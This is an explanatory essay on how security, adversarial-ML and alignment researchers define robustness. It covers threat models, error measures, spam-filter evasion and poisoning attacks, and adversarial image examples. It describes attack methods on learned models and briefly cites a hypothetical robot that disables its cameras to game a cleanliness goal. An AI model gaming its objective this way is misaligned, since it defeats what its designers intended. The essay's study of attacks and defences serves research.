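# How security researchers and alignment researchers came to mean different things by robustness

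## Three research communities and the terms they use

In artificial intelligence research, robustness means that a system keeps behaving as desired when conditions change. A robust spam filter still catches spam after spammers reword their messages, and a robust image classifier still recognises a pedestrian in fog. The definition doesn't specify which changes count or how well the system must cope with them. Researchers have settled these points differently, so one can call a model robust and another can call the same model fragile without either being wrong.

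In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a 2019 experiment by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich on a defence against images designed to make a model err. Attackers had already found a way around the defence, so most security researchers would consider it a failure. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it still made the model considerably more stable under ordinary image disturbances, so whether the defence worked depends on the kind of disturbance being considered.

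Surveys report the same confusion in the wider literature. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), which covers many branches of machine learning, describes robustness as "ill-defined". *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) says that different communities' understandings of the word "overlap only a little". Three of those communities, computer security, adversarial machine learning and AI alignment, study how AI systems perform under adverse conditions, but each brought its own idea of where those conditions come from.

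### The communities

Computer security is the oldest of the three communities. Ware (1988), in *Perspectives on Trusted Computer Systems*, dates the concept to the United States in 1967. In October of that year, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. New time-shared computers let many people use one machine from distant terminals, so the armed forces could no longer protect classified files by locking the machine in a room. Security researchers try to protect information, and the proper working of the systems that hold it, from intruders, who may well be legitimate users trying to reach files that are off limits to them. They publish at conferences such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where attack papers, which describe ways to break existing systems, are a staple. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The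 Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that such papers used to be controversial and are now common.

Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attempts to make a learned model err. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first papers to 2004, on spam filters, and criticizes the many later papers that date its start to 2014, when interest in fooling deep neural networks took off. The field aims to protect a model's decisions and its training data. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a finished model, while poisoning attacks alter the training data. The community developed between machine learning and computer security, and its meetings have included a 2007 workshop on adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, which reached its tenth edition in 2017. Much of the later work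 appears at the main machine-learning conferences.

AI alignment concerns how far an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the concern to discussions in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. Alignment researchers want to protect people, in the extreme case all of humanity, from the system itself, which could cause harm without any outsider interfering. In a stock example, which Qi and colleagues repeat, a robot tasked with achieving an environment free of messes disables its own vision so that it finds none. Alignment researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, in reports from AI companies and, more than is usual in computer science, on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many of them call their subject AI safety, a broader term that also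 covers more ordinary accidents.

People move between these communities, and the boundaries have blurred since chatbots became a common test case, but the vocabularies stayed separate for longer. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 language models and found 299 matches for "safety" but five for "security", none of them about attacks on AI.

### Threat models and what the attacker knows

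A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Security engineers treat it as part of the system's specification. According to Hall and colleagues, the engineer writes down what the system is supposed to guarantee, against which threats and under what conditions, and what it does not guarantee. For example, the maker of a spam filter might assume that a spammer can write any message and can open an account to see which messages get through, but cannot tamper with the filter's training data. Readers can then tell that the filter isn't guaranteed to withstand poisoning of that data. Hall and colleagues think AI research has done better at stating positive guarantees than at identifying the failures a guarantee doesn't cover. That criticism seems fair for the word "robust" in particular, which often appears without a threat model.

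Attackers' goals usually fall under three headings, confidentiality, integrity and availability, which security textbooks abbreviate to CIA. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the information can get it. An attacker violates it by getting a chatbot to reproduce passages of private training data. Integrity means that the system performs its function without unauthorised manipulation. A spammer violates it by rewording a message to get past a filter. Availability means that legitimate users can keep using the system, which an attacker can prevent by poisoning a filter until it blocks ordinary mail. Most of what AI researchers call robustness concerns integrity, but a security engineer who asks whether a model is secure has all three in mind.

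An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their motive. Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker may know into four parts: the training data, the features (the input properties the model uses), the learning algorithm, and the parameters (the numbers set by training). A white-box attacker knows all four. Tests against such an attacker estimate the worst case, since any real attacker will know the same or less. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker whose knowledge falls between these extremes may collect similar data, train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and then try that attack on the real target. This is practical because attacks often transfer from one model to another.

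Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it looks for malware, and needs some idea of how. For example, if the detector runs each program and monitors its behaviour, adding code that never executes won't help the attacker evade it.

Security researchers have long agreed that designers should assume an attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris who wrote on military ciphers, stated that a cipher system must not depend on being kept secret and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Security should rest entirely on the key, a short secret that the users can change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder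 applied the idea to computers in 1975 as the principle of open design, which appears in the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* as "The design should not be secret."

Kerckhoffs's principle is compatible with the idea that secrecy can help. Hall and colleagues call it technically correct that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. But relying on secrecy as the main protection is a problem, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, and a hidden design gets less scrutiny from people who would have reported the flaw.

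Kerckhoffs's principle needs some adjustment for machine learning because a trained classifier has no obvious counterpart to the key. Its parameters are more like the design, and replacing them means retraining the model, after which an attack on the old version may still work on the new one. A researcher who follows the principle will therefore test a model against white-box attackers, even if its owner intends to keep the parameters private.

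### Accident and attack

The 1967 task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), distinguishes accidental disclosure, in which a failure of hardware, software or staff exposes information, from deliberate penetration, in which someone sets out to obtain information or manipulate the system. It also lists physical assault but leaves it aside. The first two can share a cause. Ware observed that operating systems are too large to test under every conceivable set of conditions, so a rare combination of user actions may open a loophole by chance. An attacker could also look for such loopholes.

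Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, gave the contrast its best-known form. They studied cryptographic protocols, in which computers identify one another by exchanging perhaps two to five messages. Such short programs ought to be easy to get right, yet researchers kept finding errors in famous ones years after publication, because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. Anderson and Needham compared the job to programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They contrasted it with Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explained to a wider public that reliable software withstands random faults, while secure software has to withstand an intelligent adversary who repeatedly causes faults on purpose.

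An example from Lin and colleagues shows that accidental errors and deliberate tampering call for different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, together with a checksum, a number calculated from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly not match, and he asks her to send it again. Now suppose Eve intercepts the message, rewrites it, and sends it on with a new checksum calculated by the same rule, so that Bob's numbers match. A longer checksum would catch more accidental errors, but Eve would still get through every time. A message authentication code would stop her because it is calculated from both the message and a secret key that only Alice and Bob share.

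The line is harder to draw with AI systems. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate changes to inputs, from robustness to changes made without malicious intent, such as sensor noise or weather. It adds that a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, can arise with or without malicious intent. A bank's fraud detector may see unfamiliar transactions because the economy has changed or because thieves have changed their methods, and it may not be possible to tell which from the data alone. Intent can also be unclear. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed provocative inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of this grey area.

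Alignment fits the division between attacks and accidents worst. When the robot switches off its cameras, its failure resembles an accident because it has no enemy. It also resembles an attack, because the robot found the loophole by pursuing its goal, somewhat as an attacker would. Random noise, by contrast, gets past a weak checksum only by chance.

Researchers also disagree about whether threat models suit this sort of problem at all. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that threat modelling exists to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas the worry about many AI systems is the harm they do to their surroundings. To assess that harm, it recommends the hazard analysis used in safety engineering, which starts from possible harms, works back to their causes, and treats an attacker as one kind of hazard among several. The argument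 is sound within its limits, but an analyst who lists attackers among many other hazards can easily underrate them, because the likelihood of an attack has to be estimated so differently from that of an accident.

### Three measures of error

Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ the correct answer for it. The model is a function $f$, so $f(x)$ is the model's answer. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores that answer; in the simplest case it is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let $P$ be the training distribution, the source of the training examples, which determines which inputs are common and which are rare.

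The usual measure in machine learning is average error on fresh examples from that same source:

$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $(x,y)\sim P$ means that the pairs of inputs and answers come from $P$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the share of inputs the model gets wrong.

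After a distribution shift the inputs come from somewhere else. Write $Q$ for the new source, and the average becomes

$$R_{\text{shift}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

Nothing about $f$ has changed. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) uses "robust" only for methods that keep both of these averages small, and "generalizability" for doing well on new data.

An attacker has no interest in averages. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to send, each with its correct answer. The worst error is

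$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in A}\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

where $\max$ picks out the largest loss anywhere in the set. With a loss of 0 or 1, this equals 0 if the model is right on every allowed input and 1 if there is so much as one failure.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs and receives 10,000 inputs a day. It makes about one error every ten days, which would please most engineers. Then the inputs shift, perhaps because a hospital has bought new scanners, and the classifier fails on 1 in 100 of them. It now makes 100 errors a day, a thousand times as many as before. Now suppose an attacker finds a single input on which it fails. As long as the classifier gives the same answer to the same input and nobody blocks the attacker, the attacker can resend that input and succeed every time. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but its error rate is 0.00001 on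 ordinary inputs, 0.01 after the shift and 1 under attack.

The attacker must first find the input. Trying ordinary inputs at random would take about 100,000 attempts on average, or ten days of the classifier's normal traffic. White-box access can greatly shorten the search, since the attacker can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a mistake. Either way, the attacker has to search only once. Qi and colleagues make the same point with a fault that would be triggered by chance one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the route to it can trigger every time. They argue that estimating probabilities from past failures therefore works tolerably well for accidents but poorly for attacks.

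Different repairs also improve each measure. If engineers remove half of the failures that ordinary users meet, the first average falls by half, but the worst error stays at 1 until they fix the last failing input in $A$. Security researchers therefore tend to reject a defence once a single attack gets past it, and Qi and colleagues warn that this habit may lead people to neglect easy precautions that would have prevented many accidents. They find the opposite habit among chatbot developers, who collect many forbidden requests and train the model to refuse them. This lowers the average error over that fixed collection, but a determined user may still find requests outside it that the model fails to refuse.

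Within $A$, the worst error is the stricter test, because a model that is right on every input in the set has zero average error on any distribution that stays inside the set. This guarantee doesn't extend to inputs outside $A$, so if $A$ contains only images with tiny alterations, a perfect score gives no assurance about fog. Statisticians have a compromise, which is to choose a collection of possible distributions and find the highest average error that any of them produces. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) contrasts guarantees of this kind with guarantees for the case of no shift.

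Such a choice can even change which of two models ranks higher. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its accuracy falls faster as the simulated attacks grow stronger, until the other classifier is better. Which one a buyer should choose therefore depends on how strong an attack they expect. All three formulas also assume that $y$ is the right answer. Alignment researchers often doubt this, because the designers' idea of a correct answer may not capture what the designers want, and a model can then score perfectly on every measure and still do the wrong thing.

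## Spam filters (2004 to 2010) and robustness as the attacker's cost

If a threat model allows every possible message, every spam filter has a worst-case error of 1. A spammer could copy an ordinary business letter, add one line of advertising, and be fairly sure it would be delivered, but such a letter would sell very little. Spammers work for money, and each change that hides an advertisement from a filter either takes effort or makes the advertisement less persuasive. The researchers who began adversarial machine learning had these attackers in mind, and they judged a filter largely by how much these changes cost a spammer who wanted to get past it.

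### Classification as a game

Filters that learned from examples worked well at first. Then spammers began breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and padding their messages with innocent words, and engineers had to rework the filters by hand after each new trick. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues aimed to automate part of that work. Existing methods could cope with gradual changes in data, but they didn't allow for changes that depend on the classifier, such as spammers altering their messages to get past the filter.

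Dalvi and colleagues modelled the problem as a game. The spammer starts with a message $x$ and can turn it into a disguised version $x'$ at a cost $W(x,x')$. If $\Delta U$ is what the spammer gains when a blocked message gets through, a disguise pays only when

$$W(x,x') < \Delta U$$

A rational spammer looks for the lowest-cost disguise that gets past the filter, and leaves the message unchanged if even that costs too much. For the filter's owner, losing a legitimate message is usually far worse than letting one spam through.

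The experiment used mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. In the simplest version of the attack, each added word cost the simulated spammer 1 unit and each delivered spam message earned 20, so up to 20 words were worth adding. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, the standard type at the time, which gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. This filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer did nothing and all 481 when the spammer added words. A version adapted to account for the attack missed 93 when words were added. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted one missed 164.

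The adapted filter works out which spam messages could have been altered to produce each message it receives. A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible stops as soon as the message passes, so a message looks suspicious if removing any one of its innocent words would make it fail. An undisguised message that looks like spam may well be innocent, since a real spammer would have disguised it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *The security of machine learning* that a spammer who changes nothing can therefore get some messages past the adapted filter that the original would have caught.

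The defence also makes the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows every weight in the original filter but nothing about the adaptation, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns for many rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Once spammers had used a set of innocent words, the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam, so the spammers moved on to others. The first set then began to look innocent again.

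In the paper that Biggio and Roli treat as the start of adversarial machine learning, Dalvi and colleagues used "robustness" to describe how their algorithms handled ordinary distribution shift, not spammers. They had trained the filters on one collection of mail and tested them on another, to imitate changes that no attacker causes, and performance had dropped only slightly.

### Counting words and queries

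Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. Theirs is a black-box attacker, who starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns the rest from test messages, or queries. They defined the minimal adversarial cost of a filter $f$ as

$$\text{MAC}(f,a)=\min_{x:\,f(x)=0} a(x)$$

where $f(x)=0$ means that the filter passes message $x$, and $a(x)$ is what it costs the spammer to send $x$ instead of the message that would sell best. The formula gives the price of the cheapest message that gets through.

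Suppose a filter adds up word weights and passes any message that scores below 2. A spam message scores 6, and each innocent word the spammer adds subtracts 0.5. The spammer needs nine words, because eight only bring the score down to exactly 2. If each word costs 1 unit and there is no cheaper trick, the filter's robustness for this message is the minimal adversarial cost, 9. The spammer will add the words if a delivered message earns 20, but not if it earns 5.

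If the filter's owner halved the weight of innocent words to 0.25, the spammer would have to add 17 of them instead of 9, but the filter would also block more legitimate messages that contain suspicious words. Without that change, a spammer who discovered three words that each subtract 2 from the score would need to add only those 3 instead of 9.

This measure is closely related to the worst error. The filter catches every version of this spam that costs the spammer 8 or less, so its worst error on that set is 0. If the set also includes versions that cost 9, the worst error is 1. Lowd and Meek in effect asked how large the set of allowed inputs could grow before the filter failed, rather than fixing the set in advance.

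They also proved that, for filters of this kind, an attacker can find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum if every changed word adds the same cost. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker starts from the message that passes, then repeatedly undoes an unnecessary change or replaces two changes with one. The attacker doesn't need to know which words can ever affect the filter's decision, which may be computationally intractable to work out.

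The same year, Lowd and Meek measured the attacker's effort on real mail in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

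| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries: words common in other English text but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Queries until enough innocent words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Queries to find the most innocent words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made a spam more likely to be caught, because so many spams already contained them. The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam in ordinary use, but it gave some words very large weights, which made it much easier to beat with queries. It was therefore the less robust filter when measured by the attacker's cost.

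Whether 60,000 queries is too many for a spammer depends on the scale of the attack. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for someone sending 10 million messages, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. The best word lists made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. But this was a single round, and the simulated spammer had no chance to look for new words. Lowd and Meek could only assume, and said they hoped, that engineers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new lists.

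### Kinds of attack and the work they take

Retraining creates an opening of its own, since an attacker may be able to influence what the filter learns. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, therefore classified attacks by three properties, which they refined in 2010:

- **Influence:** a causative attack is what later researchers usually call poisoning, and an exploratory attack is what they call evasion.
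- **Security violation:** an attack may violate integrity or availability, two of the three headings from security textbooks.
- **Specificity:** a targeted attack concerns a particular message or victim, while an indiscriminate attack succeeds with any of a broad class.

Padding a spam message with innocent words is an exploratory integrity attack. In a causative integrity attack, the spammer tries to mistrain the filter before a later campaign. For example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order may then learn to treat those words as innocent.

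Availability attacks interfere with legitimate mail, and they don't have to involve poisoning. In an exploratory availability attack, the attacker might forge the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies fill the victim's inbox.

Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much work one causative attack would take. Their example is a simple intrusion detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats anything outside as suspicious. It then retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants a particular intrusion accepted keeps adding points at the edge of the sphere nearest to it, and the sphere creeps in that direction. If the detector starts with $N$ ordinary points and the attacker wants to move the sphere by $D$ times its radius, the number of attack points $M$ must satisfy

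$$M \ge N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

With 1,000 ordinary points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points, two radii at least 6,390, and three at least 19,086. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance. Few results from this period give such a clear lower bound on an attacker's effort, but the detector is deliberately simple, and in the model, all the new data come from the attacker. Barreno and colleagues used "robustness" chiefly for resistance to tampered training data, whereas Lowd and Meek had used "robust" for filters that withstand padding.

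### Poisoning SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, a real filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that the victim would correctly label every attack message as spam. The attack depends on that label because each message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words, and the filter learns to associate all of them with spam.

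They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron email. They then added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. With these added, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would give up on such a filter, and the spammer's advertisements would then reach them.

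The 1% figure makes the attack sound subtler than it was. Nelson and colleagues noted that when attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained over six times as many words as the original training set. A check on message length would probably have exposed them. Nelson and colleagues believed an attacker could adapt to such checks but didn't test this.

They also tried a targeted version, in which a dishonest contractor tries to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the target messages. Blocking one bid could win the contractor a whole contract, so a cost that would put a spammer out of business might not deter the contractor.

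One defence was to train small filters with and without each new message and reject any message that clearly made them less accurate. In the first tests, it caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't detect targeted attacks, whose effects may not show until the target message arrives. In further tests in 2010, Barreno and colleagues found that the defence made training about a hundred times slower. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes classified correctly from 97% to 95%. They warned that it might also reject useful examples of new kinds of spam.

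### Practitioners' doubts

Some people who built spam filters doubted that any of this mattered much. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, observed that companies selling statistical filters tended to say poisoning didn't work, while those selling other kinds tended to say it did. He used "poisoning" for any attempt to confuse a filter with extra words, so the term covered evasion too.

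Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical filters, had argued in 2002 that the most useful innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work. These differ for each recipient, and spammers have no way of knowing them. This is a good argument for personal filters, but a weaker one for filters shared by many users, like those Lowd and Meek trained on Hotmail data.

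Graham-Cumming's own experiments also suggested that attacks took a lot of effort. Adding random words got only 0.04% of spam through. He then sent one user 10,000 spams, each with a hidden remote image that showed whether it had arrived, and found words that worked. The user could stop this by turning off remote images. He also flooded a filter with 341,700 spams, each containing a single made-up word, to dilute the evidence against real spam words. This got 101 extra spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable."

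The SpamBayes attack two years later needed far fewer messages, which weakens the first half of that conclusion. But it didn't show that spammers were using such attacks. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that the known attacks by spammers tended to be exploratory attacks on integrity. They studied causative attacks because these are unique to machine learning and potentially more harmful. Real spammers almost certainly misspelled and padded their messages, but the evidence for systematic queries or poisoned training data comes mostly from simulations.

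### Reactive and proactive defence

Such simulations can still help a designer find weaknesses before spammers do. In *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) distinguished this proactive approach from the usual reactive one. In the reactive approach, a spammer notices that a filter blocks "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. Engineers collect the new spam and retrain the filter, and the spammer tries another spelling. A proactive designer starts from a threat model, simulates the attacks, fixes the weaknesses that matter, and repeats the process before releasing the system.

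Roli and colleagues expected this to delay each step of the contest and make the attacker spend more time, skill and resources, but they didn't claim it would eliminate errors. A spam filter probably can't do more than that, because it has to let some mail through, and a spammer who spends enough time and resources will eventually get something delivered. Barreno and colleagues also warned that changes that help against the worst attacks generally make a filter less effective on average. The filter's owner can still try to make evading it take so much effort that another attempt isn't worthwhile for the spammer.

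Image spam may have ended that way. In 2005 spammers started putting their text inside pictures, where ordinary filters couldn't read it. Engineers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, so spammers obscured the images with random noise. Researchers then trained classifiers on the images' visual features. The volume of image spam fell after its peak in 2006 and 2007, but Roli and colleagues considered the cause debatable. The new filters may have deterred spammers, or the images may have become too expensive to produce and send.

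## Small changes to images and robustness as accuracy under bounded attack

The noise that spammers spread over their pictures was easy to see, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a deep neural network could misclassify a photograph after changes too faint for a person to notice. The paper named such images adversarial examples. Researchers then spent years trying to build networks that would resist them, and came to measure robustness as the share of test images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one by up to a fixed amount. This measure leaves out the effort an alteration takes, which Lowd and Meek had counted for spam.

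### Two discoveries in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what networks learn, and security didn't come into it. They expected a good network to be robust to small changes, since a small change can't turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else. To test this, they took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

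$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ is the network, $r$ lists the change to each of the image's $n$ pixel values, and $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method.

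According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected the search to alter the background or the shape of the object. Instead, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Random changes did far less damage than changes found by search. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel found by search reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. Many of the changes found by search also worked on other networks. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of digits altered to fool a larger one, but made no errors on digits with random noise, even though the noise was larger than the alterations.

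Battista Biggio and colleagues reached a similar result the same year while studying attackers. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they credited the classifier's nonlinear form. Biggio's group suspected that the attack didn't suit that kind of classifier. They used the gradient, which shows how to change an input so that the classifier's score moves fastest, and evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

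Biggio and Roli complain that researchers studying deep networks rediscovered much that their own field already knew, including attacks developed on a substitute model and attacks that follow the gradient in many small steps. Biggio has an obvious interest in this history, but the complaint is also technical. Many newcomers assumed that an adversarial example must use the smallest possible change. That makes sense for studying how sensitive a network is, but a malware author would use whatever changes are available to make the detector as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend measuring accuracy over a range of attack strengths.

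### A limit on every pixel

Szegedy's search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, based on a simple explanation of why small changes work. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the spam filters did. An attacker who can change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ will raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. If the weights have an average size of $\bar{w}$, the total moves by

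$$\varepsilon\,\bar{w}\,n$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\bar{w}=0.1$, the total changes by 1 if there are 1,000 inputs and by 100 if there are 100,000. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large effect.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost as if they were, because this makes them easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

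$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

As before, $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla_x\,\ell$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that change.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the limit $\varepsilon$ by the precision of digital images, which often record only 256 levels of brightness. A classifier should not react to a change smaller than one level. But in their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, a quarter of the distance from black to white. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered in this way.

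They then trained the same kind of network on both ordinary digits and digits altered to fool its current version. After this adversarial training, its error rate on altered digits was 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two trials. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one comparison, so it looked useful even without an attacker.

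### Accuracy under attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training a precise objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the perturbation set, the changes the attacker is allowed to make. Usually $S$ contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel's value by more than $\varepsilon$, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$. The attacker picks the change in $S$ that causes the greatest loss, $\ell$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over images $x$ and correct labels $y$ from the training distribution $P$. The designer chooses the network's parameters, $\theta$, to minimize this average. During training, $\ell$ has to be a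 smooth score that reflects the network's confidence, because a loss of 0 or 1 gives no gradient.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random change within $S$ and takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss. It then moves any pixel that has gone past its limit back to that limit, and repeats the process. They ran the attack on several images, from 100,000 different starting points for each, and the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network trained to withstand this one should withstand the rest.

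To score a finished network, researchers use a simpler quantity, often called robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only if the network is right after every allowed change. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon=0.3$, Mądry's network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit was 8 brightness levels out of 255. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under attack.

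Robust accuracy takes the worst-case change to each image but averages over the images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that it is therefore not a worst-case guarantee. An attacker given a random CIFAR-10 photograph could fool Mądry's network a little over half the time, but one who could choose the photograph would always succeed. The network misclassifies about one photograph in eight without any alteration.

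The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. The formula uses the worst change in $S$, but a tester can measure accuracy only against the worst change that an attack has found, so the true accuracy may be lower. When Mądry and colleagues gave their attack on the MNIST network 100 steps instead of 40, and 20 random starts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3%. They invited other researchers to attack their networks and see whether accuracy would fall further.

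### Defences that failed

Many other defences did much worse when outsiders attacked them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued, without mathematical proof, that their defences would withstand white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

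Some of the defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker could run an image through the real defence, then calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step had changed nothing. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Other defences altered each image at random, which changed the gradient each time, so the attacker averaged it over many random alterations. Both are adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

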